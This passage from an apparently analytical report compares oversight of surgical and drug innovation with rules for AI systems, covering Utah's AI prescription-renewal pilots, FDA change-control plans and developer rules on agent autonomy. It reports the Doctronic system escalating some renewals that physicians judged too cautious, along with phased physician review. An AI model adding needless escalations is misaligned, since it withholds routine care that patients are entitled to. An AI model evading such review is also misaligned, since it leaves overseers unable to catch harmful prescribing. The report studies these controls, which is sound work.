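Late inspection helps least in surgery, where the damage may already be permanent. Surgeons also face few outside checks when they try something new. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, but no equivalent body approves operations. Research review does not apply either if the surgeon's purpose is to help the individual patient.

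### Who checks a new operation

*Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of controls that starts with the surgeon's own judgement. Some surgeons argue that no further control is workable, because technique is hard to measure and varies between surgeons. They add that an unexpected complication can require a new idea within minutes. This last argument is sound, but only for emergencies, and surgeons plan many new techniques in advance.

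The next level of oversight is the surgeon's own department, where review can mean an informal conversation with colleagues, a case conference or the chair's approval. Colleagues are quick and understand the anatomy, but may share the surgeon's biases and the hospital's financial interests. A hospital-wide committee can add lawyers and ethicists, but it takes longer and its standards vary between hospitals.

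In many British hospitals, a surgeon who wants to introduce a procedure submits a proposal to a local committee. The committee can approve it or tell the surgeon to run a study, which needs a research ethics committee's approval. Patients in a study must receive written information and a choice about taking part, and researchers must report any harm, whereas local approval may guarantee none of these protections.

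Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*, asked 157 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England and Wales for their policies on new procedures and devices. Twenty had no policy and nine did not reply. Of the 113 policies they analysed, 109 explained when a case should go to the local committee, and only 34 explained when it needed research ethics approval.

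Cases usually go to the local committee because somebody is doing the procedure for the first time. Sixty-nine policies covered procedures new to the organisation and 67 those new to the clinician, but only 36 asked for evidence. A well-tested operation can therefore need approval at each hospital that adopts it, while a hospital needs no approval to continue a poorly tested one it has offered for years. The most common reason for requiring ethics approval, in 15 policies, was that the national advisory body NICE had classed a procedure as suitable for research only.

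Hospitals also disagreed about which committee should handle the riskiest cases:

| Situation | Policies that allow local approval | Policies that recommend research ethics approval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain or changed outcomes | 28 | 5 |
| Staff need extra training | 26 | 2 |
| Nobody has done it anywhere before | 6 | 7 |

Two policies appear in both columns of the first row. Forty-two policies covered "major" modifications, but only nine gave an example of one, and no policy defined an "established" technique. Fifty were past their review date when the researchers received them. A surgeon who wanted to avoid research review could often find policy wording that allowed it.

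Cousins and colleagues could not tell how closely hospitals follow these policies, but they cite reviews of three new surgical techniques in which the share of studies that reported ethics approval ranged from 25% to 67%.

### When the innovator decides what counts

Any committee depends on doctors recognising that they are doing something new. Earlier research, mostly with surgeons, had found that doctors struggle to distinguish innovation from ordinary variation between practitioners. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation*, interviewed 31 Australian doctors in surgery, reproductive medicine and cancer care. These doctors said little about ordinary variation. Most regarded innovation as distinct from both standard practice and research, but the doctors could not say clearly where the boundaries lay.

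Some cancer specialists counted treatment in a clinical trial as innovation, and some considered innovation part of everyday care. Several doctors doubted that off-label prescribing qualified, because it is so common. Others counted only new treatments that work. A hospital could not use that definition to decide which cases to review, since nobody knows beforehand whether a treatment will work. The researchers had sought out doctors with a record of innovating, so less experienced colleagues may define innovation differently.

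Wiersma and colleagues propose matching oversight to four features of an innovation: whether it is deliberate or accidental, whether it is major or minor, whether it complicates or simplifies care, and whether the doctor chose it freely or had no alternative. They argue that this might have prevented injuries from transvaginal mesh, an implant for pelvic organ prolapse. Surgeons adopted mesh in the late 1990s without formal oversight, and it harmed hundreds of thousands of women. Under the proposed model, mesh would have needed the chief of surgery's written approval and a national registry.

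That argument benefits from hindsight. A surgeon in 1998 who already used mesh to repair hernias could have called the new use a minor change. Gupta and colleagues' scheme has the same weakness, since it relies on surgeons to identify an innovation and then work out how much oversight it needs. A registry that recorded every mesh implant would have depended less on how each surgeon classified the operation.

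### Stages instead of a single decision

The IDEAL framework, which a group of surgeons and researchers published in 2009, replaces one decision about approval with a sequence. The number of patients exposed grows as evidence accumulates:

1. **Idea.** A surgeon tries the procedure on one patient or a few and reports the result, good or bad.
2. **Development.** A small number of surgeons refine it on a planned series of patients and record each change.
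3. **Exploration.** More surgeons use it and measure results in the same way, which shows how long it takes to learn and whether a fair trial is possible.
4. **Assessment.** A trial compares it with the existing treatment, with random assignment if possible.
5. **Long-term study.** Registries follow patients to detect rare or late harm.

The order matters because a surgeon's first patients may do badly only because the surgeon is still learning, so a trial that starts too early can make a good procedure look bad. Cousins and colleagues favour small early studies with ethics approval, in which surgeons can still adjust the technique but patients know that it is new. Wiersma and colleagues point out that IDEAL mainly suits surgical techniques that progress in sequence from a first attempt to formal research. It is also only guidance, so a surgeon can stop at the second stage and keep operating.

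Starting a trial too late is just as damaging, because doctors and patients may already have made up their minds.

### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and this limits the dose a patient can survive. To get around this limit, oncologists removed and froze some of a woman's marrow or blood stem cells, gave her 2 to 10 times the standard dose, and then returned the cells so that her marrow could recover. The idea was plausible because higher doses of some drugs had shrunk more tumours in the laboratory and in patients.

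According to GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the number of American women who had this treatment for breast cancer rose from about 522 in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994. Estimates of the total for the 1990s range from about 30,000 patients, in Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*, to more than 41,000, in Mello and Brennan's *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (2001). The total is uncertain partly because the main registry recorded only about half of the transplants.

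The early studies were small and seldom had adequate comparison groups. An influential 1993 study found that women who had transplants went longer without a relapse than patients from earlier years. But doctors had chosen who received a transplant, so these women may have had better prospects to begin with.

Reviewers for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, repeatedly concluded that the evidence for transplants was insufficient. Insurers had a financial reason to agree, because a transplant cost $80,000 to more than $150,000, while conventional chemotherapy cost $15,000 to $40,000. But they began covering transplants as patients sued and newspapers reported on dying women whose insurers had refused to pay. Twelve insurers told GAO that they had considered the early clinical evidence, but also the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven states eventually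 required insurers to cover the treatment.

Meanwhile, the trials that could have settled the question were short of patients. Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010) report in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* that fewer than 10% of the women who had the treatment in the 1990s were in a randomised trial. The three trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute needed about 2,000 women in total, half the number who had transplants in 1994 alone.

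Women had a reason to stay out of the trials, which might assign them to conventional chemotherapy when a nearby hospital would give them the transplant for certain. Honest consent forms also put the trials at a disadvantage. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research for the public, reproduces a newspaper account of two trials that expected to enrol about 1,000 women in three years and took seven. To join, a woman had to sign a form that spelled out her grim prognosis and stated that transplants had no proven advantage, while an enthusiastic doctor outside the trial might tell her that a transplant could save her life.

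Other trials were delayed too. *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) lists one that took from 1991 to 1998 to enrol 511 women and a Japanese one that took from 1993 to 1999 to enrol 97. In 1995 a South African trial reported that transplants prolonged survival, which encouraged more doctors to offer them. An investigation later found that the lead researcher had invented the data.

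In May 1999 researchers presented three genuine trials, two American and one Swedish, at a cancer conference. None found that women who had transplants lived longer. Later analyses pooled the trials:

- For cancer that had spread to other organs, Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, combined six trials with 866 women. Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, a difference of about seven weeks that could be due to chance.
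- For earlier cancer with a high risk of relapse, Cochrane's *High-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* combined 14 trials with 5,600 women. Survival at five years was the same in both groups (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04). Deaths caused by treatment were about eight times as frequent with high doses, with an interval from four to 16 times.

In Berry and colleagues' analysis, women with metastatic cancer who received the treatment went 11.0 months before the cancer progressed or they died, compared with 8.3 months on conventional treatment. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011) likewise found that the treatment delayed relapse in early cancer without significantly improving survival. Doctors who judged the treatment by how tumours responded were seeing a real effect, as were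 the cardiologists who watched extra heartbeats disappear in CAST, but neither measure could substitute for survival.

Within a year of the conference where the results were made public, the monthly number of transplants had fallen below 20% of its 1998 peak. Howard and colleagues consider this unusually fast. For comparison, three years after a trial linked the blood-pressure drug doxazosin to more heart problems, prescriptions were still at 78% of their peak.

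Hospitals that had taken part in the three trials stopped a median of 21 months after January 1999, compared with 15 months for hospitals in general. Some were probably finishing other studies, and some had specialists whose careers depended on the procedure. At most hospitals, the number of transplants dwindled before they stopped entirely, which suggests that patients and referring doctors abandoned the treatment before the transplant specialists did.

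### Two drugs for COVID-19

In early 2020 doctors were using existing drugs to treat COVID-19, a new disease. Many prescribed hydroxychloroquine, a treatment for malaria and lupus, because it had blocked the coronavirus in laboratory cells and they hoped it would do the same in patients. Some also gave steroids such as dexamethasone to calm inflammation, but the case for these looked weaker. According to *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first advised against steroids because of experience with the related diseases SARS and MERS. In a small trial during the SARS outbreak, patients who received a steroid early had more virus in their blood in the second and third weeks.

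The RECOVERY trial tested both drugs in ordinary British hospitals. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that the trial ran in 176 NHS organisations and randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. Doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient received. An independent committee examined the results as they came in, and the investigators could add or remove drugs without starting a new trial. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

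According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, 11,303 patients joined between 19 March and 8 June 2020. On 5 June the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and eleven days later that dexamethasone did. The table gives the final figures for hydroxychloroquine and the dexamethasone figures in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*:

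| Drug and patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) |
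| Dexamethasone, no oxygen | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) |

A committee that ranked the two drugs by their rationale in March 2020 would probably have approved the wrong one. Still, the worry about steroids was reasonable. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the death rate was higher with dexamethasone than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. The drug helped patients who were already struggling to breathe, especially those on ventilators. Each rationale described something the drug could do, but not how much that would matter to a particular patient.

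As with the CAST drugs, doctors could not have spotted the difference in deaths at the bedside. The average NHS organisation in the trial gave dexamethasone to about 12 patients. At the trial's overall death rates, about 2.7 of them would die with the drug and 3.1 without it.

*Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* rates the dexamethasone comparison as low-certainty evidence at high risk of bias. Staff knew who was taking the drug, so they might have treated those patients differently. Such differences could hardly explain a fall in the death rate from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* also cites a pooled analysis of five studies in which steroids helped ventilated patients but not those who needed no oxygen.

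### Which safeguards worked

Random assignment inside routine care has the best record of these safeguards. RECOVERY enrolled more than 11,000 patients in under 12 weeks, while the breast cancer trials spent years trying to enroll hundreds. Part of the difference was luck, because COVID-19 filled hospitals with similar patients and most deaths came within weeks, whereas a breast cancer trial has to follow women for years. But RECOVERY also enrolled patients in the hospitals already treating them.

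American insurers could have copied part of this for transplants, and one did. GAO reports that the health programme for military families paid for transplants through a project that enrolled women in a randomised trial. Federal civilian employees were covered whether or not they joined a trial. If every insurer had followed the military programme, far more of the women who had transplants would have helped show whether the treatment worked, and the answer would have come sooner. Some women would have resented leaving their treatment to chance, but those assigned to conventional chemotherapy would have lived about as long, with a much lower risk of dying from the treatment.

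Registries were useful, but they could not show whether transplants worked. The North American transplant registry, which began in 1991, showed how fast the procedure was spreading. *Stage III and oestrogen receptor negativity are associated with poor prognosis* cites survey figures showing that deaths within 100 days of a transplant fell from 22% in 1989 to 5% in 1995. Transplants had become safer, which made the treatment more attractive. But the registry recorded only women who had a transplant, so it could not show whether they would have done as well without one. Early registration can detect a disaster or a rapid spread, but a comparison group is needed to detect that a treatment has no benefit.

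The case for staged rollout rests mainly on what happened without it. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a book on the transplant episode, told Oncology NEWS International that oncologists had moved too quickly based on small, weak studies. In IDEAL's terms, they went from development to mass use and left assessment until later. Rettig and his co-authors wanted a public-private body to manage the step from promising early studies to randomised trials. Cousins and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Wiersma and colleagues all recommend more structured oversight, but none of them compares patient harm in hospitals with and without such oversight.

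Informal peer opinion was a poor check on transplants. Oncologists performed them with their colleagues' knowledge, and Rettig complains that the profession legitimised the treatment before anyone had properly tested it. Consulting more colleagues would have added people with the same training and hopes. The sceptical reviewers worked for insurers, outside the group that performed transplants, and could assess the evidence but not insist on a trial.

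### What oversight costs

Testing a treatment delays its use, which harms some patients. If the 683 ventilated patients in RECOVERY's usual-care group had died at the same rate as those on dexamethasone, about 83 fewer would have died. Nobody knew that at the time, and the trial took only 89 days from its first patient to the announcement of the result. More patients would have died during a slower trial. But giving every patient the drug from the start might also have killed some of those who needed no oxygen, and doctors could not have detected this without a comparison group.

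Committees add delays of their own. Gupta and colleagues warn that ethics boards are too slow for emergencies, expensive to run, and remote from the patient. Some doctors in Wiersma and colleagues' study complained about having to apply formally to use a drug off-label, or having to press companies for access to unapproved drugs. Two patient representatives who advised Cousins and colleagues wanted common standards for new procedures, but worried that more applications to ethics committees would discourage surgeons from trying anything new.

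Oversight need not discourage innovation. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, surgeons needed only their department chair's approval for an innovation, and the hospital tracked the results. Gupta and colleagues report that many of the surgeons found the policy easy to use and said it encouraged them to innovate. However, the surgeons' views are not evidence of how their patients fared.

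The largest loss may be the useful changes that nobody tries, which no hospital can count. Prior approval would also have missed one success that doctors described to Wiersma and colleagues, because it began as an accident. Fertility specialists had been placing sperm just beneath the outer shell of an egg. Once, they accidentally pushed a sperm into the egg itself, which led to a pregnancy and to a new treatment for male infertility. A committee could still have reviewed the result and decided how to test the technique before other clinics copied it.

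## What do current rules let AI agents do without approval?

Utah's contract with the AI company Doctronic includes a staged rollout of the kind that IDEAL recommends for surgery. In January 2026 the state launched the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in prescribing, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system may renew a prescription but may not start or change a treatment, so it can only continue what a clinician has already chosen for that patient. A KL anchor would be looser, because it would allow any treatment that clinicians commonly give to similar patients.

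The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive state rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. A waiver leaves federal law in force, and injured patients can still sue.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's system renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list ranges from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes pills and drugs that prevent blood clots. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs, including insulin. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs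 for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent lab tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends a pharmacy the prescription, which is marked as coming from an AI system.

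The system must pass a case to a physician licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm. Unusually complex cases also go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

Renewing a prescription is among the most routine things a prescriber does, but repeated renewals can keep a patient on a drug that a doctor would have stopped. The agreement therefore limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. The pharmacy record can also be out of date. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) that a prescription may still look active after a doctor has stopped the drug at a recent visit.

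The original list included flecainide, one of the two drugs that raised deaths in CAST. Someone who started taking it with an otherwise healthy heart and later had a heart attack would resemble the patients it harmed in that trial, so renewing the prescription could be dangerous even if the first one was sound. Doctronic's questions about new illnesses might reveal the heart attack if the patient answered them accurately.

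After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the Office proposed new conditions for several drugs:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | No renewal by the AI system |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, with any "yes" going to a physician; a physician visit at about 90 days, then two reviews a year; current laboratory results on file |
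| Prednisone and methylprednisolone (steroids) | No renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

According to *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, state officials later told the medical board that they had removed one drug from the list, presumably flecainide.

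In its memorandum, the Office also considered whether to require Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record. It decided against this, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weak, because the list includes metformin, for which the Office itself calls kidney tests relevant, and the new conditions call for blood tests with several other drugs. A better argument is that a strict requirement could shut out many of the about 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The Office also points out that a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber, though it concedes that a pharmacist usually talks to the patient face to face. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment,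 and write down the reason if they refuse.

### Three phases of review

Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter |

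Two published accounts of these phases conflict with the signed agreement. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes phase one as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement defines it by number of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires review of every decision in that phase.

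Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with its system, but its agreement with Utah sets no minimum rate that it must reach before moving on. Utah's second pilot, with a company called Legion, does set minimum rates. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to match physicians' judgment in more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Legion may use AI to renew psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Its system must immediately hand over to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

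Even a perfect record in these phases would not rule out rare harm. If none of 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or about one patient in 420.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

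Some accounts give physician agreement as 97% instead of 91%. Both figures are correct. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and Fierce Healthcare explains that 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of the two found appropriate. Out of every 100 requests, the results come to roughly this:

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
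| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second did not | 4 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 2 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Physician found it too cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better measure because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, so they could reverse objections but not approvals. They would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals if they had checked those too. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Legion needs, if the state counts disagreements the same way for both companies.

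State officials told the medical board that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. Second physicians sided with the system in about two-thirds of disputed renewals, which gives the claim some support. But a fair comparison would need two physicians to judge the same random set of cases. The sample was also small, and all the reviewers worked with Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

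There is less evidence about patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. As with the sepsis programs, physicians' agreement with the system's choices does not show that those choices improved patients' health.

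Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. It has room to do so because the system is overcautious in escalating nine of every 100 requests. But a system that escalates less will sometimes fail to escalate a case that needed a physician, and the results from before the change would not show how often. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

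### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

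The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a physician was still approving every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Their answer addresses the immediate danger but not the board's main objection, which applies fully once physicians stop checking renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians objected to the same step, opposing any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time.

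Other critics worry that patients will have less contact with their doctors if renewals become too easy. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may not learn of the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it does send the data to Surescripts.

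The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it launched. It was meant to test renewals that reach a pharmacy before a physician sees them, but nobody had yet published results from such renewals.

### From renewing to starting treatment

In October 2026, without waiting for those results, Utah approved three more pilots: first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's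 new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

Unlike Doctronic's pilot, the acne pilot allows its developer, Nolla Health, to have an AI system choose a treatment for a patient to whom no clinician has yet given one. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians will review the system's work in three stages. Acne is a sensible place to begin because it is rarely dangerous. Still, a system's ability to recognise when to continue a drug is weak evidence that it can choose one.

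On 24 November the Office published draft legislation for 2027 that would replace temporary waivers with permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A directive system can act first and leave the provider's check until afterwards, if it follows a protocol approved beforehand.
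- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no "meaningful review" by a provider.

A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider looks at "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. Under these definitions, Doctronic's system would apparently be assistive in phase one and directive in phase two. In phase three it would look autonomous, because physicians would see at most 10% of its renewals. The draft would also make the company responsible as a provider and leave patients free to sue for malpractice.

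The five-level scale by Liu and Liu also depends largely on who authorises each action. Doctronic's system would rise on such a scale between its first and third phases even though it would renew the same drugs at the same doses. The acne system starts new treatments, but it could rank lower than Doctronic's in phase three because a physician approves every prescription. A regulator would need a separate measure of how unusual a system's decisions are.

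### Should an AI system hold a licence?

A waiver covers one company and one task. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has proposed a model law under which states would license AI providers. Depending on the scope a state set, a licence could allow far more than Utah's first pilot does, since a licensed doctor can choose among treatments and prescribe off-label.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants systems to meet standards as demanding as those for doctors, who must first spend years in training and examinations. In slides for its medical board, Utah has sketched a version of this in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and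 the state's licensing division could then discipline the system as it does doctors. The slides also list alternatives, including physician supervision and evidence from structured clinical trials.

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine depends on judgement, context and accountability as well as reaching an answer. Under a licensing system, enough evidence of safe decisions would justify removing the physician, but on Whyte's argument, even an accurate system lacks things that a physician provides.

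Doctors' groups have a professional interest in keeping this work, and Doctronic has a commercial interest in taking it over. The doctors' case is strongest for decisions that depend on an examination or on knowing the patient, and weaker for renewals that a covering doctor would approve from a queue with little individual review. The Office describes such approvals as common in primary care. Regulators would learn more by comparing patients' outcomes under AI renewal and current practice than by comparing an AI system with an ideal doctor's visit.

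Licensing people also relies on them changing little from year to year, but software can change overnight. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who now sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

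A manufacturer of software that the FDA regulates as a medical device normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without returning to the FDA each time.

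In its December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how they will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The tests need acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes beforehand. If a modified version fails them, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

Suppose the maker of an insulin-dosing program wants to retrain it on records from more hospitals. The maker's plan could allow a new version if it predicts low blood glucose at least as accurately as before, overall and in each major patient group. The maker could then release several updates without a new submission. Extending the program from adults to children, or from advising a nurse to controlling a pump, would normally fall outside the plan because it would change what the device is for.

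The plan has to account for the combined effect of the changes as well as the effect of each one. This guards against the problem with resetting a KL anchor, where each step is small but the total change has no limit. However, the method depends on good tests. If the plan measured success by average glucose, the maker could release an update that improved the average and caused more dangerous lows.

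Some software is exempt from these requirements. Under a 2016 law, a program that supports a health professional's decision does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy slightly to let a program offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. GLUCOSE might not qualify, because a clinician cannot easily check how a neural network turned more than 70 facts into one dose.

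Under the law, whether recommending a dose is a regulated device function depends on who receives the advice and whether that person can check it. It does not matter whether clinicians routinely give the recommended dose, such as 12 units, or have never given it.

The FDA's position on conversational agents is less settled. A spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. But it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So for now, an app such as MODI needs federal clearance to adjust a patient's insulin, while Doctronic's system renews diabetes pills under a state waiver.

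### Developers' own rules

Most work that people give to general-purpose AI agents, such as writing software or handling correspondence, has no licensing board. Many of the rules on unusual actions in this work come from the companies that train the models.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. Claude may reach novel or controversial conclusions in its reasoning but should be much slower to act on them. If its reasoning leads towards an action that seriously conflicts with norms most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, even if every step seems convincing.

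When Claude disagrees with an instruction, Anthropic wants it to raise the concern, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Claude should not intervene on its own initiative, and for now Anthropic wants it to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out. Anthropic argues that a model often cannot verify what it has been told or find out what others already know, and that somebody may be deceiving it to provoke a drastic response. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake, so one bad judgement can recur in many conversations.

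An agent that stops to ask at every doubt is of little use on a long task. The constitution encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible, and to be most careful just before an action that could destroy something.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, relies more on explicit permission. Under the late 2025 version, an agent and its user should share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the acceptable side effects, such as spending money or contacting people, and when it must stop for approval. The scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops unless the user renews its permission. The agent may use unusual methods within that scope, but it may not adopt goals of its own. The Model Spec specifically excludes acting as an enforcer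 of law or morality.

An agent that follows convention is most likely to fail in a new situation, where it is hardest to know what is conventional. An agent that follows an agreed scope can fail when the user doesn't foresee what the scope should include. For example, a user who asks for lower insulin costs may not think to forbid slightly smaller doses. For the 12-unit dose, both approaches would probably require the agent to explain why it favours 12 units and let the physician decide, unless a physician had already authorised doses that large.

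Software can enforce Doctronic's drug list by rejecting any request for an unlisted drug, regardless of the model's output. A constitution or specification influences a model through training and instructions, so it cannot itself block an action, and the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

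## Do medicine's norms fit AI agents?

Medicine's main rule depends on the doctor's purpose. Under the Belmont Report, a doctor may try something very unusual to help one patient, but needs a committee's approval if the aim is to learn something that applies to other patients. By contrast, Utah limits Doctronic's system to a list of drugs, and a KL anchor limits how far an agent departs from human practice.

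The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same dose. Assigning patients 2 or 4 units of insulin by coin toss to see which works better is research and needs approval. But an anchor would hardly restrain an agent that chose between those doses by coin toss. Clinicians in the earlier example gave them to 60% and 38% of patients, so the agent's KL divergence from their practice would be only 0.05 nats. A physician may give one patient 12 units without research review, but an agent anchored to those clinicians' records could never do so, because the records contain no such dose.

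| | Clinicians | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule measures | Purpose: to help this patient, or to learn something general | Statistical distance from a model of human practice, or a fixed list of permitted actions |
| Who judges | The doctor; an ethics committee if it is research; a court if a patient sues | The developer, before use; a regulator for some products |
| What evidence permits deviation | For one patient, no fixed amount; for research, an approved protocol | Enough recorded cases, a high enough proxy reward, or a mentor's answer |
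| Who consents | The patient | The hospital or user that adopts the system; patients may agree to its use but seldom to each deviation |
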